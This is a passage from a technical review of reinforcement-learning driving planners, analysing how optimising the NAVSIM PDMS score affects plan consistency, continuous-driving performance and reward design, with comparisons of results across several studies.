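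The progress score explains some of this. NoRD's reported progress rose by 9.1 points, which looks like faster driving. In fact, its planned speed fell by 0.16 m/s on average and its paths became 0.66 m shorter. PDMS gives no credit for progress when a plan scores zero on a gate, so

reported progress = share of plans that pass the gates × average progress of those plans

RL raised NoRD's pass rate from 81.7% to 92.3%, while the progress of its passing plans barely changed, from 0.846 to 0.847. The product of the two rose from 0.69 to 0.78. NoRD therefore gained mainly by colliding and leaving the road less often, which is what a designer would want. Qwen-Drive's progress rose both because more of its plans passed (96.8%, up from 94.9%) and because its passing plans went further.

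NoRD may have avoided the side effects because it started RL with many serious errors to correct. It failed a gate in 18% of scenes, so it could earn the largest rewards by fixing those failures. Even after RL, its PDMS was 84.6, lower than the other four planners' starting scores, and it had more jitter than any of them had at the start. Perhaps side effects appear only once a planner has few serious errors left to correct, and NoRD had not reached that point.

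Two features of NoRD's design are also possible explanations. It builds paths from recorded segments, which may limit how much they can wobble. Its training also omits division by the group's standard deviation, a step that the ReCogDrive and DiffusionDrive recipes include and that can inflate small gains in progress. Nobody has yet trained versions of these planners that would separate the three explanations.

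### Results with EPDMS

EPDMS adds several of the missing terms, so it should reveal some of the side effects. When Zhu and colleagues rescored the existing plans with it, the gains of the two ReCogDrive planners roughly halved. DiffusionDrive's gain fell from 2.9 points to 0.3, not distinguishable from zero. NoRD's fell less, from 10.8 points to 9.7. Zou and colleagues had reported an EPDMS of 85.5 for their new version of DiffusionDrive and compared it with five other planners, but not with the original.

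This rescoring evaluates each plan separately, so it cannot include extended comfort, which compares successive plans. Zhu and colleagues therefore also ran the full two-stage test from NAVSIM's second version on 450 difficult scenes and 5,462 artificial views. They could not evaluate DiffusionDrive on this test because the artificial views contain no lidar data.

| Measure | ReCogDrive 2B | ReCogDrive 8B | Qwen-Drive | NoRD |
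|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivable area, original positions | 82.7 → 90.7 | 84.2 → 91.1 | 88.7 → 94.0 | 65.1 → 83.6 |
| Extended comfort, original positions | 76.4 → 32.9 | 76.9 → 20.4 | 81.3 → 34.2 | 60.4 → 65.3 |
| Extended comfort, artificial positions | 68.8 → 31.0 | 68.0 → 15.3 | 64.7 → 35.1 | 52.5 → 56.3 |
| Overall EPDMS | 27.8 → 27.0 | 26.3 → 25.5 | 30.3 → 30.6 | 17.8 → 25.7 |

Extended comfort scores fell sharply for the three planners other than NoRD. A pair of plans fails this term if the motions they produce differ too much over the time they share, for example by more than 0.7 m/s² in acceleration. After RL, the larger ReCogDrive failed it about 80% of the time. Passengers may never feel the heading jitter in a single plan, but extended comfort is calculated from the simulated car's motion, so the controller had not smoothed out the inconsistency between plans.

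Only NoRD's overall gain is distinguishable from zero. The other three planners stayed on the road more often, but their lower extended comfort scores cancelled much of the benefit. For the larger ReCogDrive at the original positions, extended comfort fell by 56.4 points, which lowered the weighted part of the score by 56.4 × 2 ÷ 16 = 7.1 points. If EPDMS gave extended comfort a lower weight, the same planner might have shown an improvement. The test also used rendered camera images instead of recorded ones, even at the original positions, which may have reduced the gains too.

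These results only partly support the conclusion of *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, which credits the planner's results in several kinds of test to combining path supervision with reinforcement learning (RL). RL clearly raised the planner's PDMS, but its two-stage EPDMS rose by only 0.3 points, which could be chance.

RL does not always make successive plans inconsistent. Zou and colleagues reported an extended comfort score of 91.0 for DiffusionDrive's second version on the ordinary test scenes, the highest of the planners for which they gave a figure. Planners trained without RL can also produce inconsistent plans. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a planner, DriveSTA, on alternative paths already scored with PDMS. When they added simulated training scenes, its EPDMS on the two-stage test rose from 50.8 to 56.1, but its extended comfort at the artificial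 positions fell from 70.6 to 32.3. They point out that their training method scores each path separately and does nothing to keep successive plans consistent.

### Limits of comparing released planners

Comparing released planners shows that the optimised versions drive differently, but it can't prove that PDMS caused the differences. RL also added more training and random exploration, and DiffusionDrive's second version has a new component for choosing between candidate paths. The same training method might have produced the same jitter with another reward.

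Zhu and colleagues tested one released copy of each version. Their margins of error cover variation between scenes and between driving logs, but not between training runs, so training ReCogDrive again might have given a better or worse result. Chance alone is still unlikely to have more than doubled the jitter of both ReCogDrive sizes and of DiffusionDrive, which came from a separate project.

A direct test would train copies of one planner that differ only in the reward, for example PDMS with and without a direction term, and repeat each run from several random starting points. Researchers could try to explain NoRD's result by restricting ReCogDrive to recorded path segments or starting its RL from a much weaker imitation policy. For now, the TOAD search is the best evidence of cause because it leaves the network unchanged. It shows that optimising for predicted PDMS can make a planner worse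 at something the score omits, though the effect was modest.

### How close planners are to the ceiling

Later planners have scored higher than those in Zhu and colleagues' main comparison. In *CLOVER*, Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached a PDMS of 94.5 with a planner that generates 64 candidate paths and predicts their subscores. They warn that simply maximising these predictions can exploit the predictor's errors, so they update the path generator cautiously and keep retraining the predictor on true scores. Their result nearly matched the 94.55 that Zhu and colleagues measured for the recorded human drivers on the same test scenes. Rao and colleagues passed the human score in November 2026, reaching 95.6 with the version of DriveSTA that used extra training data.

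A planner can beat the human score without driving more safely than a human. Rao and colleagues found that human drivers averaged 94.9 on the training scenes, and that 45,413 of their paths scored below 95. All but 160 of these lost weighted points only on progress. A plan that passes every other term and covers 87% of the reference progress scores 94.6, so a planner can outscore the human by going further than the human chose to. DriveSTA's best version still has a collision score of 99.3, which implies at-fault collisions in roughly 80 or more of the 12,146 four-second scenes.

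A full score is also often easy to find in simulation. For each training scene, Rao and colleagues bent and stretched the human path in thousands of ways. Of the paths they kept, 49% scored 100 and 34% scored 0. Their search favoured promising paths, so these percentages don't apply to random plans. When so many paths in a scene share the highest score, PDMS can't distinguish the best one from the others.

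Some of the points that the highest-scoring planners still lose on PDMS reflect real driving errors. The best of DriveSTA's 64 candidate plans averaged about 99.8, but the car has to choose one without knowing what other road users will do. In a version that scored 95.1, 1.65% of the chosen plans scored 0, which accounts for about a third of the missing points. PDMS can therefore still measure progress on serious failures, even though the top scores are already close to the maximum.

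Small score differences between the leading planners are weak evidence that one is better. Rao and colleagues trained each version once, evaluated the best one on the benchmark itself 17 times during training, and reported the highest score. If those 17 scores had varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest would be expected to be about 0.36 points above the average, which is more than DriveSTA's 0.1-point lead over the next planner in their comparison.

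The planners' ranking also depends on which score is used. WA-JEPA, another planner in that comparison, has a lower PDMS than one version of DriveSTA (91.8 against 95.1) but a higher EPDMS on the ordinary test scenes (91.7 against 91.3). WA-JEPA's successive plans are more consistent, and it keeps to its lane better.

Planners' scores still differ widely on the two-stage test of difficult scenes. Rao and colleagues list EPDMS results from 38.0 to 57.1, with CLOVER at 48.3. The highest-scoring planner, however, passes extended comfort only about 44% of the time.

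## Evidence on whether gains survive continuous driving

A NAVSIM score covers a single four-second plan. On the road, a car follows only the beginning of each plan before the policy makes a new one from the car's new position. If the policy replans every half second, the car never drives the last three and a half seconds of any plan. A plan that speeds up sharply for half a second and then brakes may score well, but if the policy keeps making such plans, the car will keep speeding up and never brake.

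Small flaws in driving can also add up over a long route. Wang and colleagues give the example of a planner that drives slightly too slowly. Over four seconds, this lowers its progress score by about 2%, but on a long route it may miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time. They suggest this "snowball effect" as a possible mechanism but did not measure it. Policies such as CaRL's learn by driving continuously, so their training includes such delayed consequences, while training on single NAVSIM plans does not.

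### Two ways of moving the simulated car

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the gains of five optimised planners survive replanning. They used a simulator and 288 difficult scenes from *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which renders new camera images as the car moves. In each four-second scene, the planner made eight plans, one every half second, while the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

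Every planner drove every scene with two execution methods. With tracking, NAVSIM's simulated controller followed the plan, as in the single-plan tests. With playback, the simulator moved the car directly to its planned position half a second later, at the planned speed. Nothing else differed, and each planner's first plan in a scene was identical under both methods.

The table shows the PDMS, out of 100, of the resulting drives before and after optimisation, which is run-time search for TOAD and RL for the others. The changes are calculated from unrounded scores.

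| Planner | Tracking | Change | Playback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive 2B | 58.0 → 79.8 | +21.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 | −23.6 |
| ReCogDrive 8B | 62.8 → 78.6 | +15.8 | 69.0 → 49.0 | −20.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 → 83.4 | +13.6 | 78.7 → 39.8 | −38.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 → 64.8 | +18.6 | 51.6 → 67.2 | +15.6 |
| TOAD | 84.3 → 91.6 | +7.3 | 76.1 → 85.4 | +9.3 |

All ten changes are distinguishable from zero. For Qwen-Drive and both sizes of ReCogDrive, RL produced a large gain with tracking but a large loss with playback. With tracking, RL cut the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27. With playback, it raised that number from 26 to 111 and lowered the model's collision score from 96 to 75.

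Tracking is the more realistic method, because a real car can't jump to a planned position. However, part of the gain with tracking arises because the three imitation-trained versions drove worse with the tracker than without it. If each version of Qwen-Drive uses whichever method gives it the higher score, RL raises the score from 78.7 to 83.4, a gain of 4.7 points instead of 13.6. The same comparison gives gains of 11.0 points for the smaller ReCogDrive and 9.6 for the larger one. RL therefore seems to have improved these planners but also fitted them to the controller that NAVSIM uses to compute the score, so whether RL created a new failure depends on the controller in the car.

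The losses also occurred when the other vehicles reacted to the car, so replayed traffic does not explain them. Zhu and colleagues tested both kinds of traffic in an earlier set of playback runs. Qwen-Drive lost 35.8 points in reacting traffic and 38.0 in replayed traffic, and both ReCogDrive planners lost points in both.

### Speeding up with every new plan

Qwen-Drive's successive plans show how it came to leave the road. Suppose a plan has the car at 6.5 m/s in half a second and at 5.5 m/s half a second after that. When the car reaches 6.5 m/s, the policy makes a new plan, which has it at 8 m/s in another half second. The old plan would have slowed the car by 1 m/s, but the new plan's speed for the same moment is 2.5 m/s higher, so the car speeds up by 1.5 m/s. In general,

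change in speed = change in the old plan + revision by the new plan

In the earlier playback runs in replayed traffic, 82.6% of the plans from Qwen-Drive's RL version slowed down between half a second and one second ahead. But revisions raised the speed by 2.2 m/s on average, and all seven were upward in 196 of 287 scenes. The imitation-trained version's revisions lowered the speed by 0.3 m/s on average, and all seven were upward in only one scene. The RL version finished more than 2 m/s faster than it started in 249 scenes, while the imitation-trained version did so in 26.

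In one scene, which Zhu and colleagues picked as a clear example, the RL version accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road at a junction. The imitation-trained version stopped, then drove on, and after 12 seconds had reached almost the same place at 3.3 m/s, still on the road.

With tracking, the RL version's average revision fell from +2.2 to +0.6 m/s, probably because the tracker does not reproduce a sudden jump in planned speed, so the next plan starts from a lower speed. Qwen-Drive's reward also came from tracked motion, so training had hardly penalised these jumps. Zhu and colleagues caution that they have not isolated this cause.

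They did show that the loss requires replanning. When the car followed Qwen-Drive's first plan for the whole four seconds, switching from tracking to playback lowered the RL version's score by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. They also checked whether the artificial camera images caused the loss. At the starting positions, replacing recorded images with rendered ones lowered the scores of the two versions by similar amounts (7.9 points before RL and 7.1 after). But *World Engine* acknowledges that the rendered images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, so poor images may have worsened the driving once a car was off course.

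After RL, 23% of the plans from ReCogDrive's smaller planner and 28% of those from its larger one moved the car forward in the first half second and backward in the next, by more than half a metre each way. Fewer than 1% did so before RL. With playback, a car following such plans drives the forward part, replans, and drives forward again.

NoRD and TOAD kept their gains under both methods. NoRD's recorded path segments and the penalties in TOAD's search may have preserved these gains, but Zhu and colleagues did not test the planners without these features. TOAD's search lowered its single-plan score on these scenes by 0.7 points, so a single-plan test can also miss an improvement.

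Plan-R1's gain from RL persisted in a longer test. In 15-second nuPlan scenes with tracking and ten new plans a second, Zhu and colleagues found that RL raised Plan-R1's score by 3.4 points in replayed traffic and 6.7 points in traffic that reacted to the car. Its successive plans also became slightly more consistent, differing in replayed traffic by an average of 38 cm, down from 42 cm. The gains came mainly from staying on the road and making progress, while the collision score did not clearly change.

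### Eight planners on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

The reversals seem to conflict with the main result of Wang and colleagues, who collected published scores for planners tested on both NAVSIM and the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive. They found complete results for eight and calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if the planners rank in the same order on both benchmarks and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

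The rank correlation between PDMS and Bench2Drive's Driving Score was 0.90. An older open-loop measure, distance from the human driver's path, had no clear relation to the Driving Score across seven planners. Of the individual PDMS terms, progress had the highest correlation (0.83), followed by drivable area (0.71), TTC (0.59) and collisions (0.45).

| Planner | PDMS | Collision score | Progress | Driving Score |
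|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

The collision scores all lie between 97.8 and 99.5. They barely separate the planners, so their low correlation does not show that avoiding collisions matters little in continuous driving. Comfort scores are at least 99.9 for all eight planners. When Wang and colleagues multiplied only the collision, drivable-area and progress scores, they again got a correlation of 0.90, so the TTC and comfort terms added nothing for ranking these planners.

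SafeDrive has the best collision, drivable-area and time-to-collision scores of the eight methods compared, but falls from third place on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to cautious driving, which Bench2Drive penalises when the car is too slow or runs out of time. Their own data cast doubt on this explanation, because VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt overtake SafeDrive on Bench2Drive despite their lower progress scores. The Driving Scores in the comparison also come from the protocol that reports slow driving separately instead of deducting it from the score. SafeDrive may still have lost points by getting stuck in traffic, but the published averages are not enough to confirm this.

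Eight planners is also a very small sample. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. The intervals for progress (0.3 to 0.97) and collisions (−0.4 to 0.9) overlap so much that the data do not establish which predicts continuous driving better. Much of the agreement also comes from the three weakest planners, which rank in the same order on both benchmarks. Among the five planners with the highest PDMS, the correlation is 0.60, and two random rankings of five planners would correlate at least that strongly about one time in six. Repeated Bench2Drive runs of the same planner can differ by about 5 points, which is more than the gap between some adjacent planners in the table.

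### Why a good ranking can miss a bad training stage

The correlation of 0.90, even if exact, is consistent with the reversals, because it was calculated across different planners, whereas Zhu and colleagues compared each planner with its own earlier version. Suppose three planners score 84, 88 and 92 on single plans and 50, 65 and 80 in continuous driving. If optimisation adds 2 points to each single-plan score and takes 10 points off each continuous score, both tests still rank the planners in the same order, but the single-plan gains wrongly suggest that the planners have improved at continuous driving.

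Planners from different groups vary in how well they perceive the road and predict traffic, and these skills raise scores on both benchmarks. Training one planner on PDMS can also raise its score in ways that do not carry over to continuous driving, such as by producing plans that suit NAVSIM's tracker. Wang and colleagues warn that the relation between the two benchmarks' scores may be stronger or weaker within one design than across designs. They cite a Waymo study in which an open-loop measure predicted closed-loop failures within one family of planners, but Waymo varied the amount of data and computing power rather than training planners on the measure itself.

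A developer can therefore use PDMS as a rough guide when choosing between very different planners. To find out whether a training stage helped, the developer has to run the planner from before and after that stage in continuous driving, preferably with the controller the real car will use.

### World Engine: the same reward with different training data

*World Engine* provides a comparison within one planner. Li, Chen and colleagues first trained a planner to imitate human driving and looked for recorded scenes in which it crashed or left the road. They then trained it further with RL, using the PDMS formula as the reward and a penalty for departing from the imitation-trained version. They repeated this second stage with different training data:

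- **Common logs** are ordinary recorded scenes.
- **Difficult logs** are the recorded scenes in which the planner failed.
- **Synthetic replays** are artificial versions of difficult scenes with replayed behaviour.
- **Rollouts** are difficult scenes in which the planner drives in the simulator and learns from where its own actions lead.
- **The full method** uses rollouts and also varies the traffic, for example by making another car cut in.

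The table shows results on the 288 difficult test scenes. A drive succeeds if the car goes four seconds without colliding or leaving the road.

| Training data | PDMS, single plan | Success, continuous | Progress, continuous | PDMS, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second stage | 47.1 | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Common logs | 49.4 | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Difficult logs | 59.2 | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
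| Synthetic replays | 62.7 | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Rollouts | 61.9 | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Full method | 59.8 | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

Training on difficult logs raised the single-plan score by 12 points but did not change the success rate. The full method had almost the same single-plan score, but its success rate on the same scenes was 15 points higher.

Training on common logs raised the single-plan score on ordinary test scenes from 85.6 to 87.7, while success in continuous driving fell by 4 points. That fall is only about 12 scenes and may be chance. The full method's 15-point gain is about 44 scenes, which is too large to be chance. The choice of test scenes cannot explain most of this gain, because training on common logs did not improve continuous driving. It probably favours any second training stage a little, since the researchers chose scenes on which their planner tended to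 fail, and almost any change would fix some of them.

Success rates can also be misleading. With synthetic replays, success rose to 87.2% but progress fell from 46.7 to 32.5, which suggests that the planner avoided failures partly by covering less distance. The full method also made less progress than the version trained on rollouts without varied traffic, but about as much as the original planner.

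It is unclear how the simulated car moved in these tests. *World Engine* describes a tracking controller, but Zhu and colleagues report that the released program uses playback. Li, Chen and colleagues need to repeat their tests with both methods, because the choice between them reversed the gains of three other planners. Their results also show that several rounds of the second stage tended to make their small planner unstable, so a gain from one round may not last through further rounds.

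They then applied the full method to a much larger planner for Huawei's driver-assistance system, trained on 80,000 hours of driving. In simulations run on the car's own computer, collisions with vehicles cutting in fell by 45.5%, which is the figure the project advertises and the largest of six. The other collision rates fell by 13% to 24%, and events with a short TTC fell by 13%. Every type of collision fell by about as much as short-TTC events or more. This is a good sign, because short-TTC events should have fallen more than collisions if training had merely taught the planner to satisfy the TTC term.

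### Road tests

Evidence from real roads is much weaker. Li, Chen and colleagues drove about 200 km in Shanghai with the Huawei planner before and after the second stage. The safety driver had to intervene once with the original version, when it failed to respond to a car merging into its lane, and never with the new one. If the original version needs one intervention every 200 km on average, it has a 37% chance of completing 200 km without one. The test therefore doesn't show that the new version is safer. Each version would have to drive roughly 9,000 km for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the intervention rate at the usual 5% significance level.

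*TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports longer road tests by the company Motional in Las Vegas. The tests show what happens when safety rules help to select the path. They do not show how training on a benchmark score affects driving on the road, because none of the four planners learned from one. DriveIRL generates candidate paths and picks the one that a network trained on human driving rates as most human-like. DriveIRL-Safe first removes candidates that look likely to end in a collision. MCTS searches for a path that scores well on a hand-written reward, which penalises collisions and small gaps. TreeIRL uses the same search to find 100 good paths and then picks the most human-like.

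| Planner | Collisions, all simulated scenes | Collisions, difficult cut-ins | Miles per safety takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | 1% | 34% | 1.43 |
| DriveIRL-Safe | 1% | 16% | 6.76 |
| MCTS | 1% | 31% | 7.68 |
| TreeIRL | 1% | 19% | 17.89 |

The safety filter made takeovers almost five times less frequent, but test staff noted about twice as often that the car was driving too slowly. Choosing the most humanlike path found by the search more than doubled the distance between takeovers, compared with using the search alone.

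The four planners had the same collision rate over all 7,051 simulated scenes, even though they differed more than twelvefold on the road, so the metric had clearly saturated. Some of the differences appeared on the 134 difficult cut-ins, but there DriveIRL-Safe ranked slightly ahead of TreeIRL. Takeovers are also an imperfect measure because they reflect the safety driver's judgement. Tomov and colleagues simulated the same situations again and found that many would not have ended in a collision.

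The road tests also support the finding that a planner's performance depends on how the car executes its plans. Motional tried two programs for turning plans into motion, a slow one that solves a detailed optimisation problem and a fast one that only smooths the path. DriveIRL braked harshly once in 40.8 miles with the slow program and once every 8.7 miles with the fast one. MCTS braked harshly more often with the slow program, once every 5.2 miles, than with the fast one, once every 9.2 miles. Each test covered only 35 to 64 miles, so the exact rates are uncertain.

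Tomov and colleagues suspect that MCTS braked harshly because of replanning. MCTS plans as if the car has already carried out its previous command. While the slow program was still working on a gentle braking command, MCTS made several more plans, each braking harder than the last. By the time the program caught up, the latest plan was a sudden hard stop.

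## Trials of combined reward terms

The planners that did worse in continuous driving had trained mainly on PDMS or a close variant, so an obvious response is to change the reward. Several research groups have combined the components of PDMS differently or added terms for behaviour that PDMS does not measure. Most of these trials raised the benchmark score, but few groups measured anything outside the benchmark.

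### Three paths under a sum, a gate and a layered reward

Suppose a car is about to pass a cyclist and its policy proposes three paths, all comfortable. On the fast path, the car hits the cyclist near the end of the path's four seconds. The close path passes every safety check but leaves the cyclist little room. On the wide path, the car slows down and leaves plenty of room. Let F be 1 if a path passes every hard safety check and 0 otherwise, S a graded safety margin from 0 to 1, and P progress from 0 to 1.

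| Path | F | S | P | Sum (S + 2P) | PDMS | Layered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 2.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Close | 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 2.20 | 0.94 | 2.46 |
| Wide | 1 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 2.10 | 0.83 | 2.60 |

Each method ranks a different option first. The sum ranks the crash first because progress makes up for the missing margin. With equal weights on S and P, the wide path would rank first (1.50), but the crash (1.40) would still rank above the close path (1.35). Good weights are hard to find by hand. *DriveMind* (2025) compared several hand-designed rewards and found that one weighted sum made the car waver in its lane, while another made it too cautious because the safety penalties dominated. With rewards made only of penalties, the car barely moved.

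The PDMS gates rule out the crash but give the wide path no advantage. Both safe paths pass the TTC check, so the one that goes further scores higher. CaRL's reward also multiplies progress by penalties, which prevents a policy from earning reward for safety while neglecting everything else. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) tested this by removing the factors for speed, lane position and heading from a reward based on a vision-language model's judgement of safety. The policy then stayed nearly still much of the time and succeeded in only 40% of its drives, and its collisions happened at 9.5 km/h on average.

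The layered reward, which uses the RefineDrive planner's formula, ranks the wide path first. It is a weighted sum with a safety bonus too large for any amount of progress to outweigh.

The differences matter most when no sampled plan crashes, which is the usual case for a competent planner. If a group contains only the close and wide paths, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so under PDMS the close path gets an advantage of +1 and the wide path gets −1, and training discourages the wide path. The layered reward reverses the signs.

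Pass-or-fail rewards can also stop providing any training signal. *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used GRPO to train a model that answers questions about driving scenes. By the end of 500 training steps, all eight answers in every group received the same reward, so the model had nothing left to learn from. The paper proposes either continuous rewards or extra weight on safety-critical questions. Only continuous rewards would help here, because giving a question more weight doesn't create differences between the rewards for its eight answers.

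### RefineDrive's layered reward

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RefineDrive*, trained a vision-language planner in three stages. The planner first learned to copy human driving. The researchers then collected scenes in which it crashed or left the road, and trained it to state what went wrong and to produce a safe path close to its failed one. Last came RL with the reward

R = 2F + (1 − 0.5F) × S + 0.25 × F × P

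F is 1 only if the path causes no collision, stays on the road and passes the TTC check. An unsafe path receives a reward of S alone, which is at most 1. A safe path receives 2 + 0.5S + 0.25P, which lies between 2 and 2.75. Progress therefore affects the reward only if the path is safe.

The margin score S averages three factors: clearance from obstacles, TTC and distance from the road edge. Each factor combines the smallest margin with the time of the first violation:

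(1 − ρ) × margin + ρ × (time of first violation ÷ length of the simulation)

The margin runs from 0 to 1, and the second fraction is 1 if no violation occurs. With ρ = 0.5 and a margin of 0, a collision after 1 s scores 0.13 on the clearance factor and one after 3.5 s scores 0.44. PDMS gives both plans 0 if they hit a road user. The clearance factor therefore lets a policy learn which crashes were closer to being avoided, even when all its sampled plans crash. S can also saturate, because extra room above an upper limit earns nothing more, but the designer chooses that limit.

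The audit's break-even calculation shows that this reward is stricter than PDMS. A car with a full margin earns 2.5 if it stands still and 2.75 if it makes full progress. If a crash earns 0.4, driving beats standing still as long as the crash risk is below 0.25 ÷ 2.35, or about 11%, compared with 42% for PDMS. The layered reward still favors driving at crash risks far higher than any human driver would accept. A policy might also learn to hang back, because half of the margin scale is worth as much as all the progress in the scene.

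Sun and colleagues compared RL on PDMS with RL on the layered reward, starting from the same corrected planner. Both raised progress from 82.0 to 87.2. Training on PDMS lowered the collision score from 98.7 to 98.2 and the TTC score from 95.9 to 94.9, while the layered reward left both unchanged. Overall PDMS was 91.1 after training on PDMS and 91.7 after training on the layered reward.

The drop in the collision score under PDMS corresponds to roughly 60 more collisions in about 12,000 test scenes. That is too many to be explained by the choice of scenes, although a second training run might have gone differently. By the standard used so far, training on PDMS created a new failure in this case, which showed up in the benchmark's own collision term even though the total score rose.

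It is less clear that layering was the cure. Sun and colleagues also applied the layered reward to planners that had skipped the correction stage or gone through a different version of it. Comparing each planner before and after RL gives a more mixed result:

| Planner before RL | Collision score | TTC | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.6 → 97.8 | 95.4 → 94.1 | 81.1 → 88.8 |
| Corrected with the human's path | 98.6 → 98.1 | 95.7 → 94.7 | 81.6 → 89.0 |
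| Corrected with a nearby safe path, no diagnosis | 98.5 → 98.2 | 95.7 → 95.3 | 81.7 → 87.5 |
| Corrected with a nearby safe path and diagnosis | 98.7 → 98.7 | 95.9 → 95.9 | 82.0 → 87.2 |

In three of the four cases, the layered reward made the planner collide more often. The planners that gained the most progress also tended to lose the most safety. Ranking every safe plan above every unsafe one apparently doesn't prevent planners from giving up safety for progress. One possible reason is that the reward ranks plans after they have been simulated, while the planner has to act before the outcome is known and may choose a plan with a slightly higher chance of a crash to make more progress. Another is that when no plan in a group fails, the safety bonus cancels out, and GRPO enlarges the remaining differences in progress and margin.

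Compared with PDMS, the layered reward adds the margin score, makes TTC a hard condition, gives progress less weight and drops comfort. Sun and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so the trial can't show which one helped.

The only test outside the reward was the finished planner's EPDMS score on the ordinary scenes. It scored 89.4 overall, but its direction score of 98.1 and lane-keeping score of 94.4 were each the second lowest among the seven planners compared. Without the same scores from before RL, it is unclear whether the layered reward caused these low rankings.

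### Deciding which plans may earn credit

Another approach keeps PDMS unchanged but restricts which plans training can reinforce. *OWMDrive* (2026) gives every plan that collides or leaves the road the same fixed negative advantage. All other plans get their usual advantage or zero, whichever is higher, so training never discourages a safe plan for being slower than others in its group. In a group with only the close and wide paths, the close path still gets +1, but the wide path gets 0 instead of −1.

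Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving*, use a stricter rule in their method, AMPT. A plan can earn positive credit only if it is safe and no other eligible plan in its group is at least as good on progress, TTC and comfort and better on at least one of them. The plan also must not do much worse on driving direction, which PDMS omits, than a safe reference plan for the same scene. Finally, it must make enough progress, so that the policy can't earn credit just by slowing down to improve TTC.

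The rule is meant to keep gains in progress from offsetting losses in safety. But NAVSIM scores TTC and comfort as pass or fail, and most of a good planner's plans pass both, so comparing these terms separately doesn't distinguish those plans. Among them, only the plan with the most progress is unbeaten, so the rule would credit the close path but not the wide one, just as plain PDMS does.

When every plan in a group fails, ordinary GRPO has no good example to reinforce and may still reward the least severe failure. AMPT gives none of the plans positive credit, ranks the failures by severity, and weakly trains the planner towards the safe reference plan.

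With the same imitation training, ordinary GRPO reached a PDMS of 90.3 and AMPT's credit rule reached 91.0. The full method, which adds two more training stages, scored above zero in 440 of the 658 scenes where the original planner had failed all five attempts, compared with 367 for ordinary GRPO. The two extra stages may account for part of that difference.

AMPT's EPDMS results give no sign that the extra direction condition improved the planner's direction or lane-keeping scores, which were 99.0 and 91.7. The published scores for ReCogDrive, which has the same architecture, are higher, at 99.5 and 96.6, though this is not a controlled comparison.

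### Bonuses for plans that are already safe

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, added a progress bonus to PDMS, available only to plans that pass the collision, road, TTC and comfort checks:

reward = PDMS + λ × EP × (2 − EP)

The bonus rises steeply with progress for slow plans and levels off near full progress. Four training runs, each with a different value of λ, started from the same partly trained planner and continued for five more epochs.

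| λ | PDMS | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bonus) | 88.738 | |
| 0.5 | 88.749 | +0.010 |
| 1 | 88.840 | +0.101 |
| 2 | 88.720 | −0.018 |

The best setting raised PDMS by a tenth of a point. In similar comparisons in the same paper, the 95% margins of error were around 0.2 points, so the bonus may have had no effect. A small effect on PDMS also doesn't guarantee a small effect on driving. At λ = 1, the close path in the example would earn 1.92 and the wide path 1.67, more than double their difference under PDMS. The gate prevents unsafe plans from earning the bonus, but among safe plans the bonus strengthens the preference for progress over room.

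Ma and colleagues also tried stronger safety penalties, subtracting up to 1 point for a collision and up to 1 point for leaving the road, on top of the PDMS gates that already penalise both. This didn't help, although in theory it should matter, because scoring a collision −1 instead of 0 lowers the break-even crash risk for standing still from 42% to 21%. When applied while training the part of the planner that corrects headings, the penalty reduced the number of scenes with a collision from 204 to 201 but raised the number in which the car left the road from 497 to 522, and PDMS fell by 0.18 points. When applied to the part that corrects positions, it left both counts slightly higher and PDMS 0.16 points lower. Neither drop in PDMS is clearly distinguishable from zero.

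The training method may explain why the penalty had so little effect. Ma and colleagues rescale the advantages so that their overall size stays the same under every reward. If a group contains only perfect plans and crashes, lowering the crash score from 0 to −1 doubles the gap between their scores, but rescaling can cancel much of that increase. The penalty then changes little except the relative weight of different kinds of scene in training.

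*ExploreVLA* (Sheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) encourages new behaviour by giving unusual paths a bonus, but only if their PDMS is above a threshold. The planner also predicts future camera images, and its uncertainty about the images that would follow a path measures how unusual the path is.

Sheng and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for the bonus and got PDMS results of 90.25, 90.21, 90.22 and 90.36, compared with 90.19 without the bonus. About 99% of the sampled plans already scored above 0.6, so the lower thresholds excluded almost none of them, and only 0.9 usefully separated the plans. They conclude both that the method isn't sensitive to the threshold and that 0.9 begins to separate safe exploration from unsafe.

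The PDMS formula contradicts the second conclusion. A plan that collides, leaves the road or fails the TTC check scores at most 0.58, so a threshold of 0.6 already excludes every safety failure that PDMS can detect. Raising it to 0.9 also excludes uncomfortable plans and those with less than 76% of the reference progress. The higher threshold therefore mostly tests progress, and a car that sensibly waits for a pedestrian could lose its bonus while one that squeezes past could keep it.

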